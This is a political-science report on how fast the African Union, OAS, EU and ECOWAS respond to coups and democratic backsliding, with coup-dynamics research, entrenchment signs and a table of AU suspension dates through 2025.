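# How quickly international organizations respond to coups and democratic breakdown

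## What can an international organization do when a member's government is seized?

International organizations can punish a member state after someone seizes power there, but they take anywhere from days to years to act. The Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, on 3 July 2013, and the African Union suspended Egypt from all its activities two days later. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party began dismantling the democratic system after it took office in 2010, but the European Parliament did not trigger the European Union's suspension procedure until 2018, when it requested a formal warning.

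Neither the African Union's suspension of Egypt nor the European Union's delay over Hungary was inevitable. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) point out in *The Punishment Phase* that many Arab leaders were congratulating Egypt's new president while the African Union was suspending his country. *International Organizations: Enablers or Impediments for Authoritarian International Law?* (2020) attributes part of the European Union's delay to the Hungarian government's skill in using the organization's inefficiency.

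The two cases also differ in kind. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. In a self-coup the leader already holds office and illegally seizes extra powers, for example by closing parliament. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media and other checks by an elected government, often through steps that look lawful one at a time. Egypt had a coup and Hungary had backsliding. Both routes matter: Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, examined more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and found that coups and transformations guided by the incumbent were the most common ways for a regime to end. (Some of those incumbents were loosening their grip, so the second group is not all power grabs.)

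A suspended state temporarily loses some or all of its rights in an organization while keeping its obligations. A state suspended from the African Union cannot vote or attend meetings, but it must still pay its budget contributions and carry out the organization's binding decisions. Expulsion is permanent in principle, but only a handful of expulsions have lasted, and researchers usually count them together with suspensions.

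### The African Union, the OAS and the European Union

The African Union (AU) had 54 members when it suspended Egypt and has had 55, the whole continent, since Morocco joined in 2017. Membership gives a government recognition from its neighbours and a say in how Africa handles its wars. For a new ruler of doubtful legitimacy, the recognition may be more valuable. The Peace and Security Council (PSC), made up of 15 member states, decides on suspensions after coups. It acts in response to an "unconstitutional change of government", the AU's legal term for a set of events that includes coups and some abuses by incumbents. According to Hellquist and Palestini (2021), in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, the AU has mostly interpreted the term to mean military coups. They trace its readiness to punish members to the sanctions that its predecessor organized against the white-minority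 regimes of South Africa and Rhodesia.

The Organization of American States (OAS) includes the United States and nearly all the other states of the Americas. It gives smaller members a permanent forum with the US government, provides election observers, and runs a regional system for human rights complaints. Its rules on democracy grew out of Latin America's experience of military rule. In 2001 the members broadened those rules in the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the OAS now uses to respond to breaks in democratic order. Only the General Assembly, where every member has a seat, can suspend a member, and it must meet in special session to do so.

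The European Union (EU) has 27 members and by far the most to offer them: a single market, money from a common budget, and a vote on laws that bind them all. It examines applicants for democratic standards more thoroughly than any other regional organization, but Hellquist and Palestini find that it has been late and very hesitant to punish states once they have joined. To do so, member governments act through their ministers in the Council and their leaders in the European Council, and they need the European Parliament's consent.

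In all three organizations, politicians decide whether to impose sanctions for a breach of democracy. Hellquist and Palestini found no regional organization in their comparison where a court makes this decision; national representatives deliberate and vote. Each government therefore knows that the same rule could later be used against it, and that it will still have to deal with any neighbour it punishes.

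### From condemnation to force

The mildest measure is condemnation. Hellquist and Palestini do not count it as a sanction, because it takes no money or rights from the target and they reserve the word for measures that withdraw a benefit a member normally has. Condemnation is useful because new rulers want acceptance from other governments. In the first days after a coup, those governments are deciding whom to deal with, and a joint statement that the takeover was illegal makes it more awkward for them to quietly accept the new rulers.

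The next step is mediation, in which an envoy tries to broker a return to constitutional rule, or at least a date for elections. The people who seized power may have to make concessions, but in the meantime they gain a place in the negotiations and, often more usefully, time. The Union of South American Nations became the main mediator between Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela and the opposition, and it kept mediating, without sanctions, after Maduro had turned authoritarian. Its patience harmed the organization more than it harmed Maduro, and in April 2018 half of its member states stopped taking part in its bodies.

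Suspension is the first step that takes something away. The state loses its vote, its place at meetings and its influence over the organization's money and programmes. How much this hurts depends on the organization, and exclusion from a customs union or a common market costs far more than exclusion from a debating chamber. There is also a cost in reputation. In their book on states that leave international organizations or are forced out of them, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, report that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade such states, that other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them, and that they are less likely to win a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. (Whether any of this moves a junta to give up power is a separate matter.)

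Human rights bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa can all legally suspend or expel members, but Steininger (2021) finds them reluctant to do so because of the harm to the population and civil society. The punished government can also turn the punishment to its advantage by presenting it at home as foreign meddling, or it can leave the organization. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that can suspend members, impose sanctions and deploy troops, suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after their coups. All three then left the bloc and formed their own alliance, in what *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes as an effort to save face.

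Financial sanctions reach further, and they can target a whole state or named people. The Central American Integration System told the region's development bank to freeze its loans to Honduras, and the OAS imposed economic measures on Haiti. The AU and ECOWAS have both sanctioned individuals whom they held responsible for a seizure of power. The usual tools against individuals are asset freezes and travel bans. When a government depends on foreign loans, sanctions on the state affect it within a budget cycle, along with its teachers and nurses. Sanctions on individuals spare the population but hurt only those who have money or plans abroad.

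Force is a last resort and is very rarely used. ECOWAS troops entered The Gambia in January 2017, after President Yahya Jammeh had lost an election and refused to leave. The threat of force is powerful because the rulers could lose everything. But civilians may die, and the intervening states lose soldiers and spend money, so a junta can reasonably doubt that its neighbours will carry out the threat. The EU's treaties do not provide for using force against a member.

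Organizations do not have to take these steps in order. The AU went almost straight to suspension in Egypt, and mediation often continues alongside sanctions.

### Four delays and a deadline

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025), an article by the political scientist Yf Reykers in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, offers a three-stage model for measuring how quickly these organizations respond. It separates the time an organization takes to recognize a crisis, to decide on measures, and to implement them. The model also accounts for how precise and how binding the measures are. That seems necessary because a vague appeal is quicker to agree on than a detailed obligation, so an organization that issued only appeals would otherwise appear fast.

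Reykers had wars, pandemics and natural disasters in mind, and tried the model out on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The outbreak shows why the stages need to be separated. The World Health Organization received official notice of cases in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an international emergency in early August, as Busby, Grépin and Youde recount in *Ebola* (2016). The delay of at least four months was slow recognition if the WHO recognized the crisis only when it declared the emergency, but slow decision-making if the notice in March already counts as recognition. Implementation was also delayed. The United States military had aircraft, medics and money, but its hospitals opened only after the epidemic had peaked, according to *MCDA deployment in natural disasters and health crises* (Grunewald, Leon and Greenwood, 2017), a study of military help in emergencies.

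The model applies fairly well to seizures of power, partly because a coup is easy to recognize. It happens on a known date, and often a general appears on television. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, such a moment gives an organization's members a fixed point around which to organize a response. Backsliding has no such moment, so somebody has to judge that a new media law, a court reform and a redrawn electoral map together amount to a breach. Hellquist and Palestini observe that regional organizations mostly lack a body that can make this judgement and get the members to accept it.

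Organizations could try to recognize a seizure of power faster by using standing monitoring systems. Eijking (2026) found in *Time frames* that rapid-response mechanisms rely more on large uniform datasets than on argument among different experts, and recruit those experts from inside the institution. These mechanisms react faster but risk losing a check on overconfidence. A false alarm would be serious if it led an organization to suspend an elected government.

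How long a decision takes depends on who has to meet and how many of them have to agree. How long implementation takes depends mostly on the measure. An organization can suspend a member almost at once, because it controls who takes part in its own meetings. To freeze a coup leader's bank accounts, it needs the cooperation of authorities in each country where the accounts are held. A military intervention requires soldiers, transport and funding. The response time covers all three stages, from the triggering event to the moment the measure comes into force.

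But a measure in force has not yet achieved anything. Reserves last for a while, soldiers still get their pay, and the new rulers may wait to see whether the neighbours lose interest. So a fourth delay belongs in the sum, the time a measure needs to have an effect on the people who seized power. Against the four delays stands a deadline. Entrenchment is the point after which those people can no longer be removed by ordinary legal or political means at tolerable cost. Outside pressure is in time only if:

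recognition + decision + implementation + effect < time to entrenchment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization suspends a state two days after a coup, but the suspension takes a year to put pressure on the junta, which is entrenched after six months. Halving the response time would gain only one day, and the pressure would still come about six months too late. A slower organization with a stronger measure, such as a loan freeze that takes a month to arrange and three more to empty the treasury, would have put pressure on the junta before it was entrenched.

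Response times for backsliding depend heavily on the starting date. The European Parliament took eight years to trigger the procedure against Hungary if the count starts in 2010, when Fidesz took office, and fewer if it starts from a later law. The test's result doesn't depend on this choice as long as both sides of the inequality are measured from the same event. Moving that event changes both sides by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether the effect comes before or after entrenchment.

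The test is still a simplification. The delays can overlap, because a credible threat may work before anyone carries it out. If threats are very effective, they prevent some coups, and those successes never appear in a record of responses. Pressure can also move the deadline. It may slow entrenchment by keeping officials and investors uncommitted, or hasten it by rallying the public behind the new rulers. Even pressure that arrives early enough can fail because it is too weak.

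The time it takes a new regime to entrench itself varies widely. It might become much shorter if those seizing power could use AI systems for work that once required many human supporters, and a response that seems reasonably fast today could then come far too late.

### How often organizations suspend a member

International organizations rarely suspend members. The dataset behind von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book covers 534 organizations and 198 countries. Their 2026 explainer in Good Authority, *Exiting an international organization*, counts 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, against 387 voluntary withdrawals since 1914. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed what they call political backsliding, which is broader than democratic backsliding and includes coups, serious election irregularities and large losses of human rights. That is roughly 70 cases in 84 years, or fewer than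 one a year across all the organizations. The number rose from the late 1990s to a peak in 2013 and then fell until 2022. Almost 80% of suspended states eventually returned, some without fully meeting the conditions.

Most organizations have no written rule for responding when a member's government is seized. In their 2014 paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined the 229 charters they could obtain and found a suspension clause in 77, or 34%. Only 18 charters combined such a clause with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organizations had ever suspended a member for political backsliding. Organizations can still suspend a member without a clause. The Caribbean Community had none but suspended Haiti in 2004 after the removal of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, while the OAS kept silent.

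Such disagreement is normal. Grundsfeld's *In the Eye of the Beholder* notes that the regional organizations a state belongs to rarely all suspend it. Grundsfeld counts 96 suspensions by regional organizations alone between 1990 and 2022, nearly as many as the book finds for organizations of every kind over a much longer period, so the two projects must use different rules about what to include.

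Counts of AU suspensions also differ. *Incidences of Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists ten suspensions by the AU and its predecessor from 1991 to 2014, while the 2014 paper has the AU suspending 14 countries between 2000 and 2013. The AU ranks first on either count, since Hardt and Sasley list one suspension by the OAS and none by the EU for 1991 to 2014. Response times in those years can therefore be compared across several AU cases, but there is only one OAS case and no completed EU suspension to time.

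## How long does a seizure of power take to become entrenched?

Soldiers usually decide among themselves within hours or days whether a coup succeeds. Successful coup leaders then need months, and sometimes years, to become hard to remove. An elected leader who dismantles democracy generally takes several years, and the process has no clear end point.

An outside organization that wants to influence a coup therefore has two deadlines, one before soldiers have chosen a side and a later one before the new rulers have secured their position. The first is almost impossible to meet. Even when the African Union suspended Egypt two days after the coup there, a new president was already in office.

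### Why soldiers settle a coup so quickly

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had joined or resisted coups. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that a soldier choosing a side wants above all to avoid a civil war, so the safest choice is whichever side is going to win. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of the book by the historian Danny Orbach, most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with their decision.

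Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player's best move depends on what the others do. Suppose ten garrisons surround a capital, and eight of their commanders privately prefer the president to the two who are plotting against him. If each of the eight expects the others to stay loyal, all eight do, and the plotters go to prison. If each hears that the rest have joined the plotters, all eight join too, and the president falls even though most of the commanders wanted to keep him. Both outcomes are stable, since no commander gains by being the only one to switch.

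Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how small groups might seize power, argues that plotters with a tenth of the army could win a coup. Eight loyal commanders could save the president by comparing notes, but doing so is dangerous when the plotters may already be in charge. Davidson makes this argument while discussing Singh's book in episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP.

Plotters therefore try to convince other soldiers that the coup will succeed. They take over a radio or television station and announce that they have already won and that the senior generals support them. They occupy ministries partly to make the announcement believable. In another tactic from Singh's book, as Davidson describes it, plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent.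 Generals are better placed to do this than captains, and Singh finds that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank.

Once officers believe that one side is winning, they join it, which makes the belief true, and the losers usually surrender or flee. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's camp persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were isolated and that their troops were deserting. The plotters were no longer sure of their own soldiers, so they called off their attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. The German coup attempt of 20 July 1944 collapsed in an afternoon. Officers began to abandon the conspiracy after Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive.

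Orbach thinks that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. When junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also cites Turkey as evidence that Singh puts too much weight on control of the media. Another limitation is that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana.

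These cases weaken Singh's list of what sways officers more than they weaken the idea of coordination. Both the emperor's order and Erdoğan's appearance gave officers a reason to think the coup was failing. Both coups also ended within days, which supports the claim about speed.

### The seven-day rule

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain one of the main datasets on coups, which they introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They took this threshold from earlier researchers and admit that it is "somewhat arbitrary". They needed a cut-off for cases like Moscow in 1991, where the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev but could not keep power.

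They considered counting a coup as successful when the conspirators install a government of their choosing. But coders would then have to know what the conspirators really wanted, and coup leaders nearly always say they want freedom and democracy. Some may mean it. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for example, held elections and barred soldiers from standing.

Under the rule, nobody can classify a coup until a week has passed. When an attempt began in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne entered it provisionally on their data page and promised to code the outcome within a week. They also warned of substantial revisions, so any total from their data may change.

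About half of all coup attempts succeed. The 2011 article lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the data, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts (49.9%). Success rates differ widely between countries, with nine of 13 attempts succeeding in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela.

The data leave out self-coups and plots that never became open action. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, does include conspiracies. It lists 472 coups that succeeded, 408 that failed and 281 that remained conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%.

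### The months after a coup

A coup can pass the seven-day test without its leaders becoming entrenched. In Africa, coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 held power for a median of 22 days before transferring it, according to Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*. Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, notes that soldiers often kept their influence after the transfer, and that some later ran for office. Even so, within three years, as many as half of the coups between 1990 and 2017 had led to something researchers would call a democracy.

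That pattern has ended. Powell found in late 2024 that the military had not handed power to a civilian, even a figurehead, after any African coup since 2021. Yekple and Mitkov found the same in March 2026, except that coup leaders in Chad and Gabon had held elections to confirm themselves in office. Organizations responding to coups now face soldiers who intend to stay, whereas before 2020 the soldiers were often about to leave anyway.

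Rulers who intend to stay often begin with purges. A ruler's most dangerous rivals are other officers, who would have to coordinate to remove him. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that any coup, successful or failed, temporarily weakens their ability to coordinate, which gives the ruler a chance to dismiss them. Koga's data on military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003 support the argument. Outside organizations may therefore find within months that the officers who might have pressed for a return to civilian rule are gone.

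Control of broadcasting helps plotters win over soldiers in the first hours and later helps them keep civilians from organizing. Mali's junta has banned opposition protests, and Burkina Faso's has abducted opponents and forced critics into the army. A junta that keeps people off the streets removes pressure to democratize. Yekple and Mitkov cite research by Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who found that coups tend to lead to democracy only when large popular movements accompany them.

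Control of money matters just as much. A junta can raise the defence budget and appoint loyal officers to important economic posts, so that more people depend on it for their income.

Foreign recognition helps those who seized power entrench themselves, because a recognized government can borrow and sign contracts. *Understanding Africa's Coups* attributes the recent rise in coups partly to inconsistent responses from other governments, which have in effect recognized some juntas and not others.

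A timetable for elections helps a coup leader win recognition, because it gives foreign governments a reason to wait. Gabon's transition, one of the quickest of the recent wave, took twenty months from the coup to the election, as Thurston notes in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?* The soldiers who seized power in Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 announced a one-year transition. Gabon's coup leader, General Oligui Nguema, put loyalists in charge of drafting the new constitution and then won more than 90% of the vote. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya promised in September 2021 to hand power to a civilian government, but DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that he was a candidate in the December 2025 election. Once a coup leader has won such an election, other governments find it harder to demand a return to constitutional rule, because he can say it has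 already happened.

### How long post-coup rulers last

In a thesis on coups and self-coups, Zhu measured how long rulers stay in office after seizing power. Those who came to power through a coup lasted an average of 6.6 years after the coup, while leaders who used a self-coup to extend their time in office lasted an average of 9.4 years after the self-coup. Of 154 rulers installed by coups, at least 61 were still in office after five years and 32 after ten. Of the 60 self-coup leaders, at least 41 were still in office after five years and 19 after ten.

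These averages are too high for coups in general, because Zhu left out every leader who lasted less than 180 days, including soldiers who handed over power within weeks. The figures describe rulers who had already survived the most dangerous period and had good prospects of staying in power.

The gap between the two groups may not come from how they took power. Once Zhu controlled for regime type and other factors, the difference in their risk of removal was no longer statistically significant. Self-coup leaders do start with an advantage, since they already run the state and don't have to build a new chain of command. Zhu counted 83 self-coups between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded, well above the rate for ordinary coups.

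*Electoral Reversals*, a study of what happens after coups, found that before the end of the Cold War most successful coup leaders kept power, but 74% of cases after 1990 led to competitive elections. The recent African coups look more like the older pattern.

### How long backsliding takes

The main source on how long backsliding lasts is V-Dem, a research project that scores how democratic each country is each year. Its researchers call a decline in democracy "autocratization", even in a country that is already authoritarian. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, uses the scores to identify 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a country moved towards or away from democracy.

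Most declines that begin in a democracy end in breakdown, meaning the country becomes an autocracy. V-Dem reports that 42% of these episodes in the last 30 years ended in a "U-turn", in which democracy broke down and then recovered. Those U-turns made up 54% of all breakdowns, which implies that about 78% of the episodes led to a breakdown.

From 1900 to 2023, 46% of episodes ended in a U-turn. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of V-Dem's research, adds that only 11% stopped before democracy broke down. The remaining 43% must have ended in a breakdown without a U-turn, or were still under way.

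Kaufman (2025) is more optimistic and points to a much larger number of backsliding episodes that never end in collapse. The sources probably differ because they define an episode differently. If researchers include only large declines, most of their cases will be serious. An organization that reacts to the first bad media law is dealing with Kaufman's wider group, in which democracy is more likely to survive but a false alarm is also more likely.

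In most U-turns, the decline stopped and reversed within about five years of starting, on average. This is the closest figure to a typical length, but it covers only countries that recovered. Where the government succeeded in entrenching itself, the decline may have lasted much longer. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of a complete case. Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian, though they might disagree by years about when it became so.

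The pace of democratic decline also varies. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem calls the speed of decline in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency "unprecedented in modern history", although V-Dem still classifies the country as a democracy.

An organization has less than five years to respond, because nobody can be sure that a decline has begun until it has gone on for a while. The European Parliament requested a warning eight years after Fidesz took office in Hungary. In an average U-turn, a country would have lost its democracy and begun to recover it within that time.

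### Signs of entrenchment

No dataset records the date on which a ruler became entrenched, but outsiders can look for signs of it.

One sign of entrenchment is undivided control of armed force. A ruler with such control can dismiss a popular general without provoking a mutiny and does not have to bargain with the commanders of rival units. Muammar Gaddafi passed the seven-day test when he took power in Libya in September 1969, but he chaired a council of twelve officers and had to share power with the others for roughly six years. In 1975 some of them tried to overthrow him and failed. He then reduced the council to five members, and in 1977 he abolished it.

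Captured courts and electoral bodies are another sign of entrenchment. The main tests are whether judges still rule against the government, whether the government obeys them, and whether election officials would announce its defeat. Formal independence is weak evidence, since a ruler can keep every institution and fill it with loyalists. The best evidence that power is not entrenched is a government's actual defeat, as in Hungary in 2026, sixteen years after Fidesz came to power.

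The third sign is that supporters can no longer safely defect. Every ruler needs officers, judges and officials to carry out orders, though AI systems that could do their work would reduce that need. As long as a minister can resign and go home, or a colonel can refuse an order and keep his pension, the ruler may gradually lose support. Once defectors face prison or exile, unhappy supporters stay, and they cannot safely find out how many of their colleagues feel the same. They therefore struggle to coordinate against the plotters, who benefited from the same problem when they took power.

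These signs tend to appear in a different order after a coup than under an elected leader who dismantles democracy. Coup leaders start with the army and may take years to acquire courts and elections that make them look legitimate. Elected leaders usually capture the courts and electoral bodies first, and may never have an army willing to fire on crowds for them. Outside pressure is more likely to work when it targets whatever the rulers still lack.

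Entrenchment is a matter of degree because a ruler becomes harder to remove gradually, and harder for some opponents than for others. A junta may be safe from voters but still at serious risk from its own officers. About seven in ten African countries that have had one successful coup go on to have another, according to African Arguments' *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix*. A second coup removes the ruler but may only install another junta.

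How much harm is tolerable in removing a regime also depends on who would suffer it. The Greek colonels who seized power in 1967 looked secure for years, and they fell in 1974 only after a disastrous intervention in Cyprus had brought Greece close to war with Turkey. They could still be removed, but only with damage that no regional organization would choose to accept.

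## How does the African Union suspend coup governments within days?

The AU normally suspends a government within a few days of a coup, because the states on its Peace and Security Council keep ambassadors in Addis Ababa who can meet at short notice, and no single government can block a vote. But the AU has sometimes waited for weeks, and it did not suspend Zimbabwe in 2017 or Chad in 2021 after their armies seized power. It has never suspended a member over a president rewriting the constitution to stay in office.

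### The rules

Africa's heads of state agreed on the basic procedure in Lomé, Togo, in July 2000, at a summit of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which the AU replaced two years later. The OAU's *Lome Declaration* (2000) lists four unconstitutional changes of government: a military coup against a democratically elected government, an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government, the replacement of such a government by armed rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election. In the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, from the same summit, the leaders chose to "restrict" the definition to these four, so they had probably considered a longer list.

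The declaration also sets the order of the response. The organization's chairman and secretary-general immediately condemn the takeover and warn the perpetrators that the organization will not recognize them. The Central Organ, a committee of member states, then meets urgently. Once it has also condemned the takeover, the perpetrators have up to six months to restore constitutional order.

Suspension applies from the start of the six months, and the government stays out of the organization's policy-making meetings throughout. If it gives way in that time, it can still avoid the next step, which is sanctions aimed at the regime, such as visa refusals, limits on official contacts and trade restrictions.

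At the same summit the leaders adopted the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act. Its one-sentence Article 30 bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from the Union's activities. That is wider than the Lomé rule, which barred them only from policy-making. But the article doesn't specify who decides which governments it applies to.

The African Union's Peace and Security Council (PSC) now makes that decision. Article 7 of the *Protocol relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* (2002) gives it the power, together with the chairperson of the AU Commission (the organization's secretariat), to impose sanctions after an unconstitutional change of government "as provided for in the Lome Declaration". The protocol came into force only in December 2003, so the Central Organ still made the decision when rebels took the capital of the Central African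 Republic in March of that year.

The most detailed rules are in the African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which member states adopted in 2007 and came into force in 2012. Article 23 repeats the four events from Lomé and adds a fifth, a constitutional or legal change that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". Article 24 requires the PSC to act when a situation may affect a state's democratic institutions or the legitimate exercise of power. Under Article 25, a suspension takes effect immediately, and the people behind the takeover may not stand in the elections that restore democracy or hold a responsible post in the state's political institutions. Article 26 requires the PSC to lift sanctions once the situation that led to the suspension "is resolved".

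Article 25 requires the PSC to suspend a state when it observes an unconstitutional change of government "and that diplomatic initiatives have failed". Read strictly, this would oblige the ambassadors to try diplomacy first. They usually suspend first and negotiate afterwards, but any member that would rather wait can cite the phrase.

The charter binds only the states that have ratified it, but the African Union can still suspend coup governments in other member states because Article 30 and the protocol apply to every member. The PSC suspended Egypt in 2013 even though Egypt had not ratified the charter.

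### From the first statement to the communiqué

The PSC's procedure removes most of the usual ways to delay a decision. Every PSC member must have a representative in Addis Ababa at all times. The chair rotates monthly in alphabetical order, and no member state may oppose putting an item on the agenda. If the crisis is in a country that sits on the PSC, its ambassador presents the government's case and then leaves the room.

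The Peace and Security Council needs ten of its 15 members for a quorum. It seeks consensus but, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which is ten votes when all 15 vote and seven when only ten do. Most suspensions pass without a public split, but members who object know that the others could outvote them.

Guinea-Bissau's suspension in 2025 is a good example of the procedure working as intended. The country voted on 23 November, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent, Fernando Dias, claimed to have won. Soldiers seized power on 26 November, before the electoral commission had announced the results.

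The AU recognized the takeover as a coup the same day. It already had election observers in the country, led by former Mozambican president Filipe Nyusi, and the chairperson of the AU Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, condemned the takeover in a press release. On 27 November the leaders of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, held an emergency meeting online. The PSC met on 28 November and heard from Youssouf, his commissioner for peace and security, two ECOWAS representatives and Guinea-Bissau's ambassador.

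The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1315 (2025)* suspended Guinea-Bissau from all AU activities with immediate effect, until the return of constitutional order. The council told the soldiers to let the electoral commission finish counting and let the winner take office. It threatened targeted sanctions on everyone involved in the coup if the soldiers kept interfering in politics. The suspension took effect two days after the coup. The AU published the decision the next day, Saturday 29 November, as Radar Africa's *AU suspends Guinea-Bissau after military coup* reported.

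### A year later in Guinea-Bissau

The soldiers did not let the electoral commission finish. They installed General Horta Inta-a as transitional president and promised a transition of one year.

The PSC discussed the situation again in March 2026 and on 18 May. By then, according to the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1347th meeting of the PSC* (2026), the authorities had closed party headquarters and private radio stations. The opposition politician Domingos Simões Pereira was in detention, and unknown attackers had abducted and murdered an activist, Vigário Balanta. The PSC called for Pereira's release and an investigation of the murder, and repeated its plan to send a fact-finding mission sometime in 2026.

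It did not impose the sanctions it had threatened in November. The meeting took place ten days before the Lomé Declaration's six-month limit would have expired, and the communiqué does not mention that limit. The leaders at Lomé had also agreed to set up a five-member committee to monitor compliance with such decisions. More than 25 years later, the Institute for Security Studies' *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* describes the PSC's sanctions subcommittee as newly established and still in need of the capacity to do its work.

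In August 2026 the junta held a referendum in which voters approved wider powers for the president and a smaller parliament (Sambu, 2026, *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028*, Associated Press). In October it barred Embaló, who was living in Morocco and wanted to run again, from returning. On 26 November, the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a postponed the elections from 6 December 2026 to 26 November 2028, saying the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote were missing.

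Four days later, Youssouf expressed "deep concern" and urged the authorities to reconsider, according to Xinhua's *AU urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider elections extension* (2026). The AU had imposed its standard penalty in two days, but a year later its officials were still asking for the release of political prisoners. Meanwhile, the officers who carried out the coup had widened the powers of the presidency, which one of them held, and were entrenched or close to it.

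### How long the AU has taken since 2003

Since 2005, the PSC has typically taken two days to suspend a government after a coup. For the earlier cases, Hardt and Sasley's *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations (1991–2014)* (2018) gives an exact date for each suspension it lists, but some of the dates are wrong. It dates Egypt's suspension to 1 July 2013, two days before the coup. It dates Madagascar's to 17 March 2009, the day the president fell, but the PSC suspended the country three days later. Its date for Mali's suspension in 2012 is a day early. It also omits Togo, which the PSC suspended in 2005 after the army installed the late president's son.

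In the table, "days" runs from the takeover to the PSC's decision. "Announced" is the day the AU made the decision public.

| Country | Takeover | PSC decision | Days | Announced | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | 15 Mar 2003 | Mar 2003, by the Central Organ | – | Mar 2003 | 2005 |
| Togo | 5 Feb 2005 | 25 Feb 2005 | 20 | Same day | May 2005 |
| Mauritania | 3 Aug 2005 | 4 Aug 2005 | 1 | Same day | Apr 2007 |
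| Mauritania | 6 Aug 2008 | 9 Aug 2008 | 3 | Same day | 2009 |
| Guinea | 23 Dec 2008 | 29 Dec 2008 | 6 | Same day | Dec 2010 |
| Madagascar | 17 Mar 2009 | 20 Mar 2009 | 3 | Same day | Jan 2014 |
| Niger | 18 Feb 2010 | 19 Feb 2010 | 1 | Same day | 2011 |
| Ivory Coast (president refused to leave) | Dec 2010 | 9 Dec 2010 | – | Same day | Apr 2011 |
| Mali | 22 Mar 2012 | 23 Mar 2012 | 1 | Same day | Oct 2012 |
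| Guinea-Bissau | 12 Apr 2012 | 17 Apr 2012 | 5 | Same day | 2014 |
| Central African Republic | 24 Mar 2013 | 25 Mar 2013 | 1 | Same day | 2016 |
| Egypt | 3 Jul 2013 | 5 Jul 2013 | 2 | Same day | Jun 2014 |
| Burkina Faso | 16 Sep 2015 | 18 Sep 2015 | 2 | Same day | 2015 |
| Sudan | 11 Apr 2019 | 6 Jun 2019 | 56 | Same day | Sep 2019 |
| Mali | 18 Aug 2020 | 19 Aug 2020 | 1 | Same day | Oct 2020 |
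| Mali | 24 May 2021 | 1 Jun 2021 | 8 | Same day | Not by Feb 2026 |
| Guinea | 5 Sep 2021 | 10 Sep 2021 | 5 | Same day | 22 Jan 2026 |
| Sudan | 25 Oct 2021 | 26 Oct 2021 | 1 | 27 Oct 2021 | Not by Oct 2026 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 Jan 2022 | 31 Jan 2022 | 7 | Same day | Not by Feb 2026 |
| Niger | 26 Jul 2023 | 14 Aug 2023 | 19 | 22 Aug 2023 | Not by Feb 2026 |
| Gabon | 30 Aug 2023 | 31 Aug 2023 | 1 | Same day | 30 Apr 2025 |
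| Madagascar | 14 Oct 2025 | 15 Oct 2025 | 1 | Same day | Not by Feb 2026 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 26 Nov 2025 | 28 Nov 2025 | 2 | 29 Nov 2025 | Not by Dec 2026 |

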